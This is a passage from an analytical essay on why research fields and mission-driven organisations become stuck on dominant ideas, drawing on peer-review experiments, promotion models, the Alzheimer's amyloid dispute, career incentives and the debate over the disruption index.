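Across these models, groups do better on hard problems if their members try several rival approaches before settling on one. Philosophers call this *transient diversity*. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later survey, Zollman (2025) lists other ways to produce it, including strong initial opinions and even confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Laboratory experiments partly support this finding. When people in networks search for the best solution to a puzzle, limiting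 what they see of each other's work sometimes improves the group's result by making them try different things. Many of the models' larger predictions remain untested.

The diversity has to end eventually, or the field never acts on what it has learned. Zollman warned in 2010 that combining limited information with extreme opinions makes disagreement too stable, and is worse than either alone (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who prefer, other things being equal, to act as their neighbours do. It finds that this preference generally makes an accurate consensus less likely and can split a community permanently.

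### Why some missions have low power

In both models, a worse theory can survive when the evidence barely separates it from its rival. Michaillat points out in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* that some fields can do little about this, because anthropologists often study small populations and macroeconomists cannot run experiments on whole countries. *Beetles* cites an estimate that the average statistical power of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences was only 0.24 between 1960 and 2011. The estimate does not measure promotion decisions, but a committee that relies on such studies will struggle to identify the better theory.

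In many missions, staff also come up for promotion before the results of their work are clear. Suppose an organisation wants to prevent a disaster that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year under the worse strategy and 0.5 per cent under the better one. Halving the danger is a great success by most standards. But suppose a committee judges staff after ten years and promotes them unless the disaster has happened. It would reject only about 10 per cent of those who followed the worse strategy and about 5 per cent of those who followed the better one. Power is therefore about 0.1. In the Akerlof–Michaillat model, a bias of 5 per cent is then enough to create a trap, and with a bias of 10 per cent the better strategy survives only if its followers hold more than a quarter of the senior posts.

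A visible result can also be ambiguous. If a bird population recovers after a charity wins a hunting ban, the cause may be the ban, or it may be that farmers stopped using a pesticide in the same years. Supporters of rival strategies can each claim the recovery as evidence for their own approach.

Committees in this position, like the examiners of psychotherapists, may have little to go by except whether a candidate shares their views, so homophily can have the most influence where power is lowest. Young mission-driven fields also tend to be small and short of data, and in Zollman's model a run of bad luck can end work on a good idea under these conditions.

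Power can be low for some of a field's claims and high for others. A conservationist cannot wait fifty years to learn whether a species has survived, but can predict how many nests a protected site will hold next spring. If rival strategies imply different numbers, a committee can compare them with the actual count before it decides whom to promote. But if the strategies imply the same numbers for decades, the committee will lack evidence to choose between them even with better promotion rules.

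## How reviewers and eminent researchers treat unfamiliar ideas

Akerlof and Michaillat assumed in their model that judges favour candidates who share their beliefs, but did not measure how strong the preference is. The closest measurements come from peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers and grant applications before publication or funding. Some experimenters have sent reviewers two versions of an invented paper that differed in only one respect. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the versions must be the reason.

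### Results that reviewers did not want

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tried this on 75 referees for a journal of behaviourist psychology, of whom 67 replied. Behaviourists at the time were rewarding children for schoolwork, and critics had begun to argue that children lose interest in a task once the rewards stop. Mahoney wrote up an imaginary experiment on this question and gave every referee the same introduction and method. For one group the results showed that rewards did no harm. For another, Mahoney swapped the data so that they showed the opposite, and a third group saw no results at all. The referees' ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 6, came out as follows:

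| | Results favoured behaviourists | Results went against them | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error in the method | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The comparison in the last row was unplanned. Because of a typing mistake, the paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Most referees who disliked the results spotted the mistake, while most who liked them missed it.

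A referee who knows the earlier research can reasonably check a surprising result more closely, but that is a poor reason to overlook a plain error in a welcome paper. The third group of referees, who saw no results, were about as generous as those who saw welcome ones, so the bias seems to have come mainly from penalising unwelcome findings.

Mahoney had only about 13 referees in each group, inferred their beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and recruited no critics of behaviourism for comparison. Two further groups received ambiguous data with a discussion section that either agreed or disagreed with behaviourism. Their average recommendations were only 0.5 when the discussion agreed and 1.4 when it disagreed. Ambiguous results seem to have hurt an author's chances at least as much as results that contradicted behaviourism.

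The referees also agreed with one another far less than they expected. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they predicted about 0.7 for every item, but the actual figures were 0.30 for the recommendation and 0.03 for the quality of the method. In the promotion model, judgements this noisy would mean low power.

Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow found a milder bias in 2000. As Geoff Watts explained in *Times Higher Education*, they invented a trial of an appetite suppressant, along with its authors and a research institute in Vienna. Half the reviewers read that the remedy was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, and the other half that it was homeopathic sulphur. The team approached 398 reviewers and got 141 usable replies. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the orthodox version, but the confidence interval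 ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true difference could have been trivial, very large or anything in between.

Reviewers have good reason to doubt homeopathy, whose remedies are often so dilute that none of the original substance remains. But the scale for importance started at "trivial even if true", so the question was how much the finding would matter if it were true. If homeopathic sulphur suppressed appetite, pharmacologists would have to rethink a great deal, so the homeopathic paper should arguably have scored higher. Reviewers seem to have marked it down for being unlikely. They did not rate its methods, reliability or discussion significantly lower, and Garrow was surprised that the overall gap was so small. Garrow thought that little research on unconventional treatments was published because very few people do any.

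### Novel proposals and close experts

Grant reviewers have a harder job than referees because they judge research that has not been done yet. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real competition at an American medical school for ideas about hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

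A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published medical literature. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. But a straight line fits the pattern badly, because reviewers' scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

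Boudreau and colleagues could randomise which reviewers assessed a proposal but not how novel it was, so they compared proposals after adjusting for topic, length and the author's record, using the 689 assessments for which they had that information. They accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average. Even so, a funder might want some of them, because a few spectacular successes can make up for many failures across a portfolio. That argument depends on reviewers being able to recognise when a proposal has an unusually wide range of possible outcomes. The researchers found no sign of this in the scores, as reviewers disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others.

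The other main finding was that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which seems to contradict the idea of homophily. The closest reviewers scored proposals roughly one point lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. They found little sign of self-interest, since the effect grew smoothly with closeness and did not depend on a reviewer's seniority.

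Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found the opposite at the NIH, where reviewers favoured work close to their own. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Suppose that two applicants have each been cited by two committee members, but the first was cited by permanent members and the second by temporary ones. If applicants like the first do better on average, the likely reason is the reviewers' influence, because both applicants were cited by the same number of reviewers.

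In an earlier version of the paper, based on almost 100,000 applications, Li (2013) estimated that each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent (for example, from 20 per cent to about 20.6 per cent). Close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li could assess the quality of even rejected applications because scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it anyway. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent.

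The two studies differ in ways that may explain the conflict. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them as a committee, while Boudreau's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals. The promotion model depends on whether a reviewer and an applicant hold the same theory, which neither study measured. Two virologists can work on the same virus but disagree about how it causes disease.

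Li's measure of quality is of limited use for studying ossification because it relies on later citations and publications, which mostly come from people in the same field. If everyone in a field had accepted a false theory, they would fund work that assumed it and then cite that work heavily, which would make their reviewers look well informed.

### Rejected papers that did well

In 2015, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62, and other journals published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without consulting a reviewer.

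This is less bad than it looks, because the journals rejected nearly everything. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all of the top 14. Expert editors should do better than chance, especially as publication in a famous journal itself attracts citations. So the editors were poor at picking out the very best papers, but this doesn't show that they were hostile to new ideas. In *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, Statsguy objects that the researchers had no data showing that the rejected papers were unconventional. A highly cited medical paper may just describe a widely used method.

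Other evidence is more favourable to editors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares papers rejected by one journal with the typical paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers did worse at 93 per cent of journals, and on average received about 40 per cent as many citations.

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on working systems of peer review. It found that reviewers are better at removing unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and that the evidence does not support the common complaint that peer review is highly ineffective. The verdict depends mostly on who the reviewers are. Changes to the procedure often affect how reviewers behave, but have little effect on their judgements of the work. If that is right, a better scoring form would not help much in a field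 whose reviewers all trained in one tradition.

### What happens after a star dies

All these studies begin with a submitted paper or proposal, so they miss any idea that a researcher abandoned because the field's leading figure was sure to oppose it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found a way to look for such ideas. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. These scientists had an average of 138 papers and $16.6 million in NIH grants.

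Azoulay and colleagues used a computer program to find the articles most similar in content to each scientist's recent papers, and these articles defined the small subfields in which the scientist had worked. They then matched the subfields of scientists who had died with others whose leading scientists were similar but had survived. If publications changed after the death in the first group but not in the second over the same years, the death was probably the cause.

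After the scientists died, their collaborators published less in the affected subfields and non-collaborators published more. In an earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues, the average increase among non-collaborators was 8.6 per cent. The extra papers came from scientists who had been working in other fields, not from rivals already in the subfield. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

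Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge an exceptionally accomplished scientist. Most of the new entry happened where the scientist who died had been that accomplished. The researchers also had records of who sat on NIH grant panels, and stars do not appear to have used their power over money or journals to block newcomers.

Obstruction may still play a part after the star's death. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that fewer entered where the collaborators were a tight group or the field relied on a narrow set of ideas and techniques.

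Whether outsiders were deterred or blocked matters in practice, because an investigator who searched the files for unfair reviews would find nothing if the outsiders had never applied. Deterrence can also be innocent, because a young scientist may avoid a subfield whose leader is brilliant and will probably get to the interesting results first. The unusually high citation counts still suggest that some valuable work was waiting, or at least that the star's death made room for it.

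The 8.6 per cent increase is modest, and it concerns ordinary biomedical research that did not involve overthrowing a major theory. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence for Planck's belief that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. They also warn against applying their findings to differently structured sciences such as particle physics, where a few very large teams do most of the research.

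### The amyloid dispute

Alzheimer's researchers have spent decades arguing about whether a dominant theory crowded out its rivals. People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, have brain plaques made of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta, and tangles of another protein called tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid builds up first and leads to the tangles, nerve cell death and memory loss. This "amyloid cascade hypothesis" guided much of the search for a treatment.

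The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's had strong support from genetics. People who inherit certain mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid develop the disease in middle age, and a rare variant found in Iceland, which reduces amyloid production, protects its carriers. But many old people have amyloid plaques and no dementia, and drug after drug aimed at amyloid failed in large trials.

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in the health news outlet STAT, based on more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas did not fit the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease. They described a group of amyloid supporters, which some called "the cabal", that had influence over journals, grants, university posts and conference invitations. Ruth Itzhaki, who has argued since the 1990s that a herpes virus contributes to the disease, has also said that she struggled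 for years to get funding for the work.

So many similar accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they are hard to interpret. According to Li, the NIH turns down more than 80 per cent of applicants, so any theory will have many disappointed supporters, some of whom will have submitted weak proposals. It would help to run a version of Mahoney's experiment in which reviewers receive the same application with either amyloid or a virus as its subject, though a lower score for the virus might still reflect an honest reading of the genetics.

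Defenders of the theory reply that funders backed amyloid because it had the best evidence. Hardy and Dennis Selkoe, another leading supporter, argued in 2016 that the failed trials had not tested the theory properly. Some drugs removed too little amyloid, most patients received treatment after years of damage, and some participants in early trials had no amyloid build-up. Critics saw this as a way to protect the theory from any possible failure. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the defence could be tested, because it implied that a drug that cleared the plaques from people at an early stage should slow their decline.

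Two antibody drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since met that condition. Their main trials, both published in 2023, enrolled people with mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid. The figures for decline are on an 18-point scale of how far dementia affects memory and daily life, where higher scores are worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
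| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average decline on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Reduction in decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug / placebo | 12.6% / 1.7% | 24.0% / 2.1% |

Both drugs cleared large amounts of amyloid and slowed the disease, which would be surprising if amyloid were merely a by-product. But the benefit was less than one point on the scale, and most of the decline still occurred. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, though the donanemab researchers linked three deaths to the treatment.

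Sceptics and supporters still disagree about whether patients would notice the difference. Sceptics point out that doctors usually call a change meaningful only if it reaches one or two points. Supporters answer that this threshold was designed for changes in a single patient, and that a small average gap may widen over the years. In draft guidance in June 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments England's health service should pay for, estimated that the drugs delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months. It judged the benefit too small to justify the cost. Reviewers who assess the whole class of drugs also have to decide whether to average these two with older antibodies that removed little amyloid. Including the older drugs makes the benefit look smaller, and supporters object that it mixes fair tests of the theory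 with unfair ones.

Earlier treatment might work better. In 2025 researchers reported on people with inherited Alzheimer's who had taken another antibody, gantenerumab. Among 22 who had started without symptoms and been treated the longest, for eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms appeared to fall by about half. The result is encouraging, but it needs a proper trial because the group was tiny and the comparison was not randomised.

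Rival approaches now get expensive tests too. In its annual survey, Jeffrey Cummings's team counted 138 drugs in Alzheimer's trials in 2025, most of them aimed at something other than amyloid. That November, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would protect the brain, had failed to slow the disease in two trials with 3,808 participants. Critics of the amyloid hypothesis can't fairly assume that the approaches they prefer would have succeeded with more money.

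The field does not look ossified today by the definition used here. Its members fund rivals to the central theory, and that theory passed a test it could have failed. But this is little evidence about the 1990s and 2000s, when most of the complaints arose. The success of an amyloid drug in 2023 cannot show whether a reviewer in 2003 was right to reject a study of viruses or inflammation, because these could contribute to the disease alongside amyloid.

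In the promotion model, a field does well if the better theory wins, but that may not be true of Alzheimer's research. If amyloid starts the disease and other processes keep it going, the best treatment could be a combination, and researchers would need to have studied each part of it. In that case, reviewers could have been right about amyloid and still delayed a good treatment by funding too little work on the other processes.

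## Career incentives and field size: why researchers choose familiar topics

Reviewers can judge only the proposals that researchers decide to write. Even a researcher who expects a fair review might avoid an unfamiliar topic, because most research careers depend on publishing something by a certain date.

### The gamble on a new topic

Suppose a junior researcher has time for one project before a contract ends, and needs one publication to get another contract. A familiar topic offers a 90 per cent chance of a modest paper worth 10 units to science, so its expected value is 9. A new topic offers a 20 per cent chance of a major paper worth 100, so its expected value is 20. A funder who cared only about science would pick the new topic, but the researcher also needs the next contract. If that contract is worth V in the same units, the familiar topic is worth 9 + 0.9V to the researcher and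 the new one 20 + 0.2V, so the familiar topic is the better choice whenever V is more than about 16.

If a hundred researchers make this choice, the field gains about 90 modest papers and gives up about 20 major ones, even though nobody was biased or made a mistake. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly complained that people in his field drift towards easy problems.

With a longer contract that allows time for three projects, the researcher could try two new topics and one familiar one and still have a 94 per cent chance of publishing something. Three familiar projects would be a better plan only if V exceeded about 350.

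The real odds of success are hard to find because failed projects seldom produce a paper. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 draft, published 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans worked backwards from the projects that succeeded. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the main American database of biomedical papers, and treated two chemicals as linked if the same paper mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links in new papers repeated earlier ones. Another 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the database.

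These are shares of links, so they exaggerate how repetitive the papers were. A paper that reports one new pair may also mention a dozen familiar ones. The share of new links hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, even though the number of untried pairs of chemicals for every known pair rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were missing opportunities even if most untried pairs were worthless. That is plausible, but the data can't show how many of those pairs were worth testing.

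The riskier papers attracted more citations. Papers with only familiar links averaged 8.38, those with a new link between known chemicals 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. For someone who wants as many citations as possible, a project that links known chemicals in a new way is worth choosing only if its chance of publication is at least 76 per cent of a familiar project's, and one that introduces a new chemical only if its chance is at least 65 per cent of a familiar project's. If familiar projects succeed nine times in ten, those thresholds are about 69 and 58 per cent. Foster and colleagues doubt that the riskier projects succeed that often, but they had no record of failures, so their conclusion that the extra reward doesn't make up for the risk is an informed guess.

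Some scientists take the risk anyway, perhaps because they hope for fame. The winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists. But a list of winners leaves out the scientists who took the same risk and failed.

### Recognition that comes too late

A new idea can also succeed too slowly to help its author. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles published in 2001 over 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. In one highly novel paper, researchers showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. The paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs, nine of them new. Other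 scientists later studied the drug as a cancer treatment.

Only 11 per cent of the articles contained any new pair. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 per cent of its subject. After 15 years, such papers had 57 per cent higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the most cited 1 per cent, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.6 per cent. Highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited tenth.

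In the first years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. A committee that counted citations at the end of a three-year contract would therefore undervalue them. Their eventual advantage came from other fields, where they had 95 per cent higher odds of being highly cited. They had no significant advantage in their own field, whose researchers usually decide on promotions. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited, was about 17 per cent lower than for comparable papers.

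Wang and colleagues adjusted for subject, team size and the length of the reference list, but they could not adjust for each paper's quality. They also ignored new pairs that no one reused within three years. They did this to remove trivial combinations, but it may also have removed some complete failures, so the true risk could be greater than they estimated.

### The cost of changing topic

Researchers can write novel papers in an area they have worked in for decades, but when they move to a new area, their work tends to have less impact. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how far papers and patents departed from their authors' previous work, and found that the further researchers moved, the less impact the new work had. The penalty also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19, which matters because many of them moved in response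 to the pandemic and not because their old research was going badly.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator of an earlier draft praised the data but thought that the study had neglected the possible benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. The second concern is reasonable, because Wang and colleagues found that work connecting distant subjects tends to be cited late.

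*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty similar to the one reported in *Nature* among people applying to PhD programmes in a new discipline. These applicants have little reputation to lose, so the loss of contacts and reputation probably doesn't fully explain the penalty. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, so admissions committees may have been put off partly by unfamiliarity. However, the pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If committees had been rejecting strong outsiders out of prejudice, the few they admitted should have done unusually well. Some of the committees' caution was therefore probably justified, unless departments also supported these students badly.

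Specialising seems to benefit researchers most early in their careers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared researchers with themselves at different times and found that a one standard deviation increase in specialisation was associated with 25.7 per cent more impact. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, though it never became negative. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switched topics less than average during their first 12 years and more than average afterwards. This pattern fits the idea that switching topics is a gamble researchers can take once their jobs are safe. It could also arise if young scientists switch because their first topic has failed.

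Staying with a familiar topic can be riskier than switching when a field changes quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine-learning researchers during the rise of deep learning and found that those who stuck to their old topics lost impact. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died also did well. Changing topics can carry a penalty on average and still greatly reward the few who move at the right moment, but a junior researcher has little way of knowing when that is.

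### Economics and its five journals

The gamble becomes harder when only certain publications count. Academic economists give particular weight to five journals: *Econometrica*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. *Publishing and promotion in economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2018) describes how young economists worry about getting into this "Top Five", which the profession uses to judge who deserves tenure, a permanent post.

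Heckman and Moktan traced the careers of economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010. According to *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, a summary from Heckman's research centre, CEHD, economists with three articles in the five journals received tenure at 4.7 times the rate of those who had published a similar amount elsewhere.

Part of that gap must reflect quality, because these journals are very selective and a department would want to keep people who can get into them. The case against the standard depends on how much good work it misses. In the published version of the study, Heckman and Moktan (2020) call the five journals a "far from reliable" screen, since a substantial share of influential articles appears elsewhere. Heckman (2017), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, ranked economics journals by impact factor. On the two-year measure, the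 *American Economic Review* came eighth and the *Journal of Political Economy* ninth, behind several journals outside the five. Impact factors are a crude test, because the top-ranked *Journal of Economic Literature* mostly publishes surveys, which attract citations easily. But the citations don't justify giving full credit to the five and little to the journals ranked around them.

A good result on an unusual question may do little for a young economist's career if the editors of five journals don't want it. Heckman and Moktan believe that judging economists by publication in these journals rewards "careerism over creativity". Their evidence that this standard affects careers is more convincing than their evidence that it makes economists less creative, because showing an effect on creativity would require a comparison with similar economists who faced a broader standard.

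Relying on a few journals can also speed up change. Orley Ashenfelter, who edited the *American Economic Review*, supported the data-based methods that spread through economics. When a field has so few editors, their preferences strongly influence whether it keeps old methods or adopts new ones.

### When a field grows

Growth might solve much of this, because a larger field has room for more people with unusual interests. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, adding researchers made a group more likely to find the better theory. That finding may not carry over to real fields, because the simulated researchers could take in all the results that reached them, while human researchers have limited time to read.

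In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) propose two ways in which too many papers could hold a field back. In the first, readers and reviewers overloaded with hundreds of new papers identify each one by its relation to famous work they already know. Authors learn to present their ideas as additions to that work, and avoid ideas they cannot present this way. Each new paper then adds another citation to the famous ones.

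The second is competition between new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interrupt one another and none gets far. A promising paper similarly needs time to spread from its first readers to their colleagues, who in a crowded field may have moved on to something else.

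Chu and Evans tested these ideas on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. Their fitted estimates for small and large fields were as follows:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a paper to reach the most cited 0.1 per cent, if it ever does | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
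| Share of papers that count as "disruptive" | 49% | 13% |

In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share of the least cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent. Even veteran researchers cited the most cited papers more as their fields grew, so habits picked up in training don't fully explain the change.

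The middle row of the table supports the sandpile idea. The few papers that reach the top of a large field do so almost at once, whereas they should take years if papers became famous by slowly gathering readers. This suggests that something else, such as a well-known author or a prominent journal, brought them to everyone's attention.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. In a small field, the fiftieth most-cited paper may have only one or two more citations than the sixtieth, so a little luck can change their order. The gaps are wider in a large field, so the ranking would be steadier even if scientists there were just as open to new ideas as those in a small one.

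Fields also age as they grow, and age could produce the same pattern. A young field may try several approaches, find a good one and attract new members because it works. Chu and Evans discuss this possibility in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They found that field size made a difference beyond the passage of time, but accept that their analysis can't rule out other causes. A stable list of famous papers is also not enough to show ossification as defined earlier, because scientists may cite a classic while disagreeing with it.

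Many mission-driven fields publish far fewer than 100,000 papers a year. In these fields, short contracts and the small number of employers probably discourage unusual work more than the volume of papers does.

### The dispute over disruptive science

The last row of the table depends on an index that is much debated among researchers who study science. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to analyse 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Members of Congress and White House officials cited the result.

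The index, called CD for "consolidation–disruption", looks at what later papers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If five later papers cite only the new paper, one cites both and four cite only the older work, CD is (5 − 1)/10, or 0.4. If instead one cites only the new paper and five cite both, CD is −0.4. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the paper made its predecessors irrelevant, and a score near −1 that it built on them.

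A paper with no references gets a perfect score of 1 from a single citation, because B and R must then be zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a bug in the plotting software had omitted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with perfect scores from the 2023 study's charts, though its calculations included them. In a second database, SciSciNet, 97 per cent of papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the originals of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had references that were missing from the databases. Since old records were more often incomplete, old work looked more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a perfect score, the decline almost vanished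 for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a fifth of the matched items in the critics' SciSciNet sample were not research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. The team also found 48 of the 100 checked papers in Web of Science, the database behind their main result, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded. That weakens the evidence that lost references caused the trend in the original data. But Holst and colleagues had also removed the perfect scores from Web of Science, with the same effect on the trend. That test removes too much, because it discards any truly disruptive papers along with the faulty records.

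Park and colleagues then removed the papers without references from the critics' data and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to their own data, the fall was 0.082 on the index. They stress that these declines are statistically significant, but that means little in a sample of over 22 million papers, and the size of the declines matters more. A change of 0.082 would move a middling paper up to the 93rd percentile, because most papers score so close to one another, but it looks tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. This may be one reason one team sees a flat line and the other sees a large decline.

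*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had changed their title to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, although their university's announcement (VUB, 2026) still says that almost all of the decline disappears. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, adds that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. Programmers fixed the plotting bug within months, but the journal took nearly three years to publish the correction, first submitted in 2023, and other researchers kept citing the original in the meantime.

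Even with better records, the index might not measure disruption, partly because reference lists have grown longer. A later paper is now more likely to share at least one reference with any given paper, which raises B and R and lowers the score even if scientists' ideas are as bold as ever. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli have raised this kind of objection, and The Economist reports that their reanalysis found disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Those who argue that disruptiveness has declined reply that most of the decline happened earlier.

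In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) make a more basic criticism of the index. In data from another study that used it, they found that Iraq (57.5 per cent) and Nigeria (56 per cent) had the largest shares of disruptive papers, while China had 26.9 per cent. Few people believe that Iraqi scientists overturn established ideas twice as often as Chinese ones. They suggest that the index may reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local references. They also note that a paper can score 0.33 after only three citations. The same doubts apply to Chu and Evans's figures for disruptive papers, but not to their findings on who gets cited.

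The best reply is that other methods also find a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report one. Some don't use citations, including a text analysis in which the average disruptive potential of American patents fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Artificial intelligence research after 2014 and fetal surgery are among the exceptions, and a purely mechanical fault in the measurement would probably have affected young, fast-moving fields too. But the three researchers who wrote the disputed 2023 study helped compile the list, and many of the 105 studies use the same index or a similar one, so their findings are not all independent.

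Scientists have probably become less likely to cite a new paper without also citing the work it builds on. Researchers still dispute how large the change is once missing references are accounted for, and nobody has shown that scientists now overturn fewer ideas. One study in the inventory found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, most of the extra papers published over that period added to existing lines of work. Researchers might have chosen those lines because their contracts left no room for failure, or because the established ideas were sound and still left useful work to do.

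## Patrons and organisations: how a movement's goals shift

An organisation that needs its next grant, like a researcher who needs the next contract, may have to choose between the work it thinks most important and the work that someone will pay for. If the organisations in a movement choose the paid work often enough, the movement's goal can change.

Sociologists have described two ways a movement's goals can shift. Funders may support the parts of a movement they find moderate or easy to understand, so those parts grow and the rest shrink. Or the people who run an organisation may start to put its survival ahead of its aim. A group that gives up a hopeless goal for a better one has responded to evidence, so a change of goal isn't ossification in itself. The danger is that money or self-protection will decide what the group works on, and evidence about the work will make little difference.

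### How funders select

Suppose a movement has a moderate wing and a radical wing of equal size. Funders prefer the moderates, who grow by 10 per cent a year while the radicals grow by 2 per cent. After 20 years the moderates make up about 82 per cent of the movement, although nobody has changed their mind and no funder has asked them to. New members then mostly learn the movement's assumptions from moderates.

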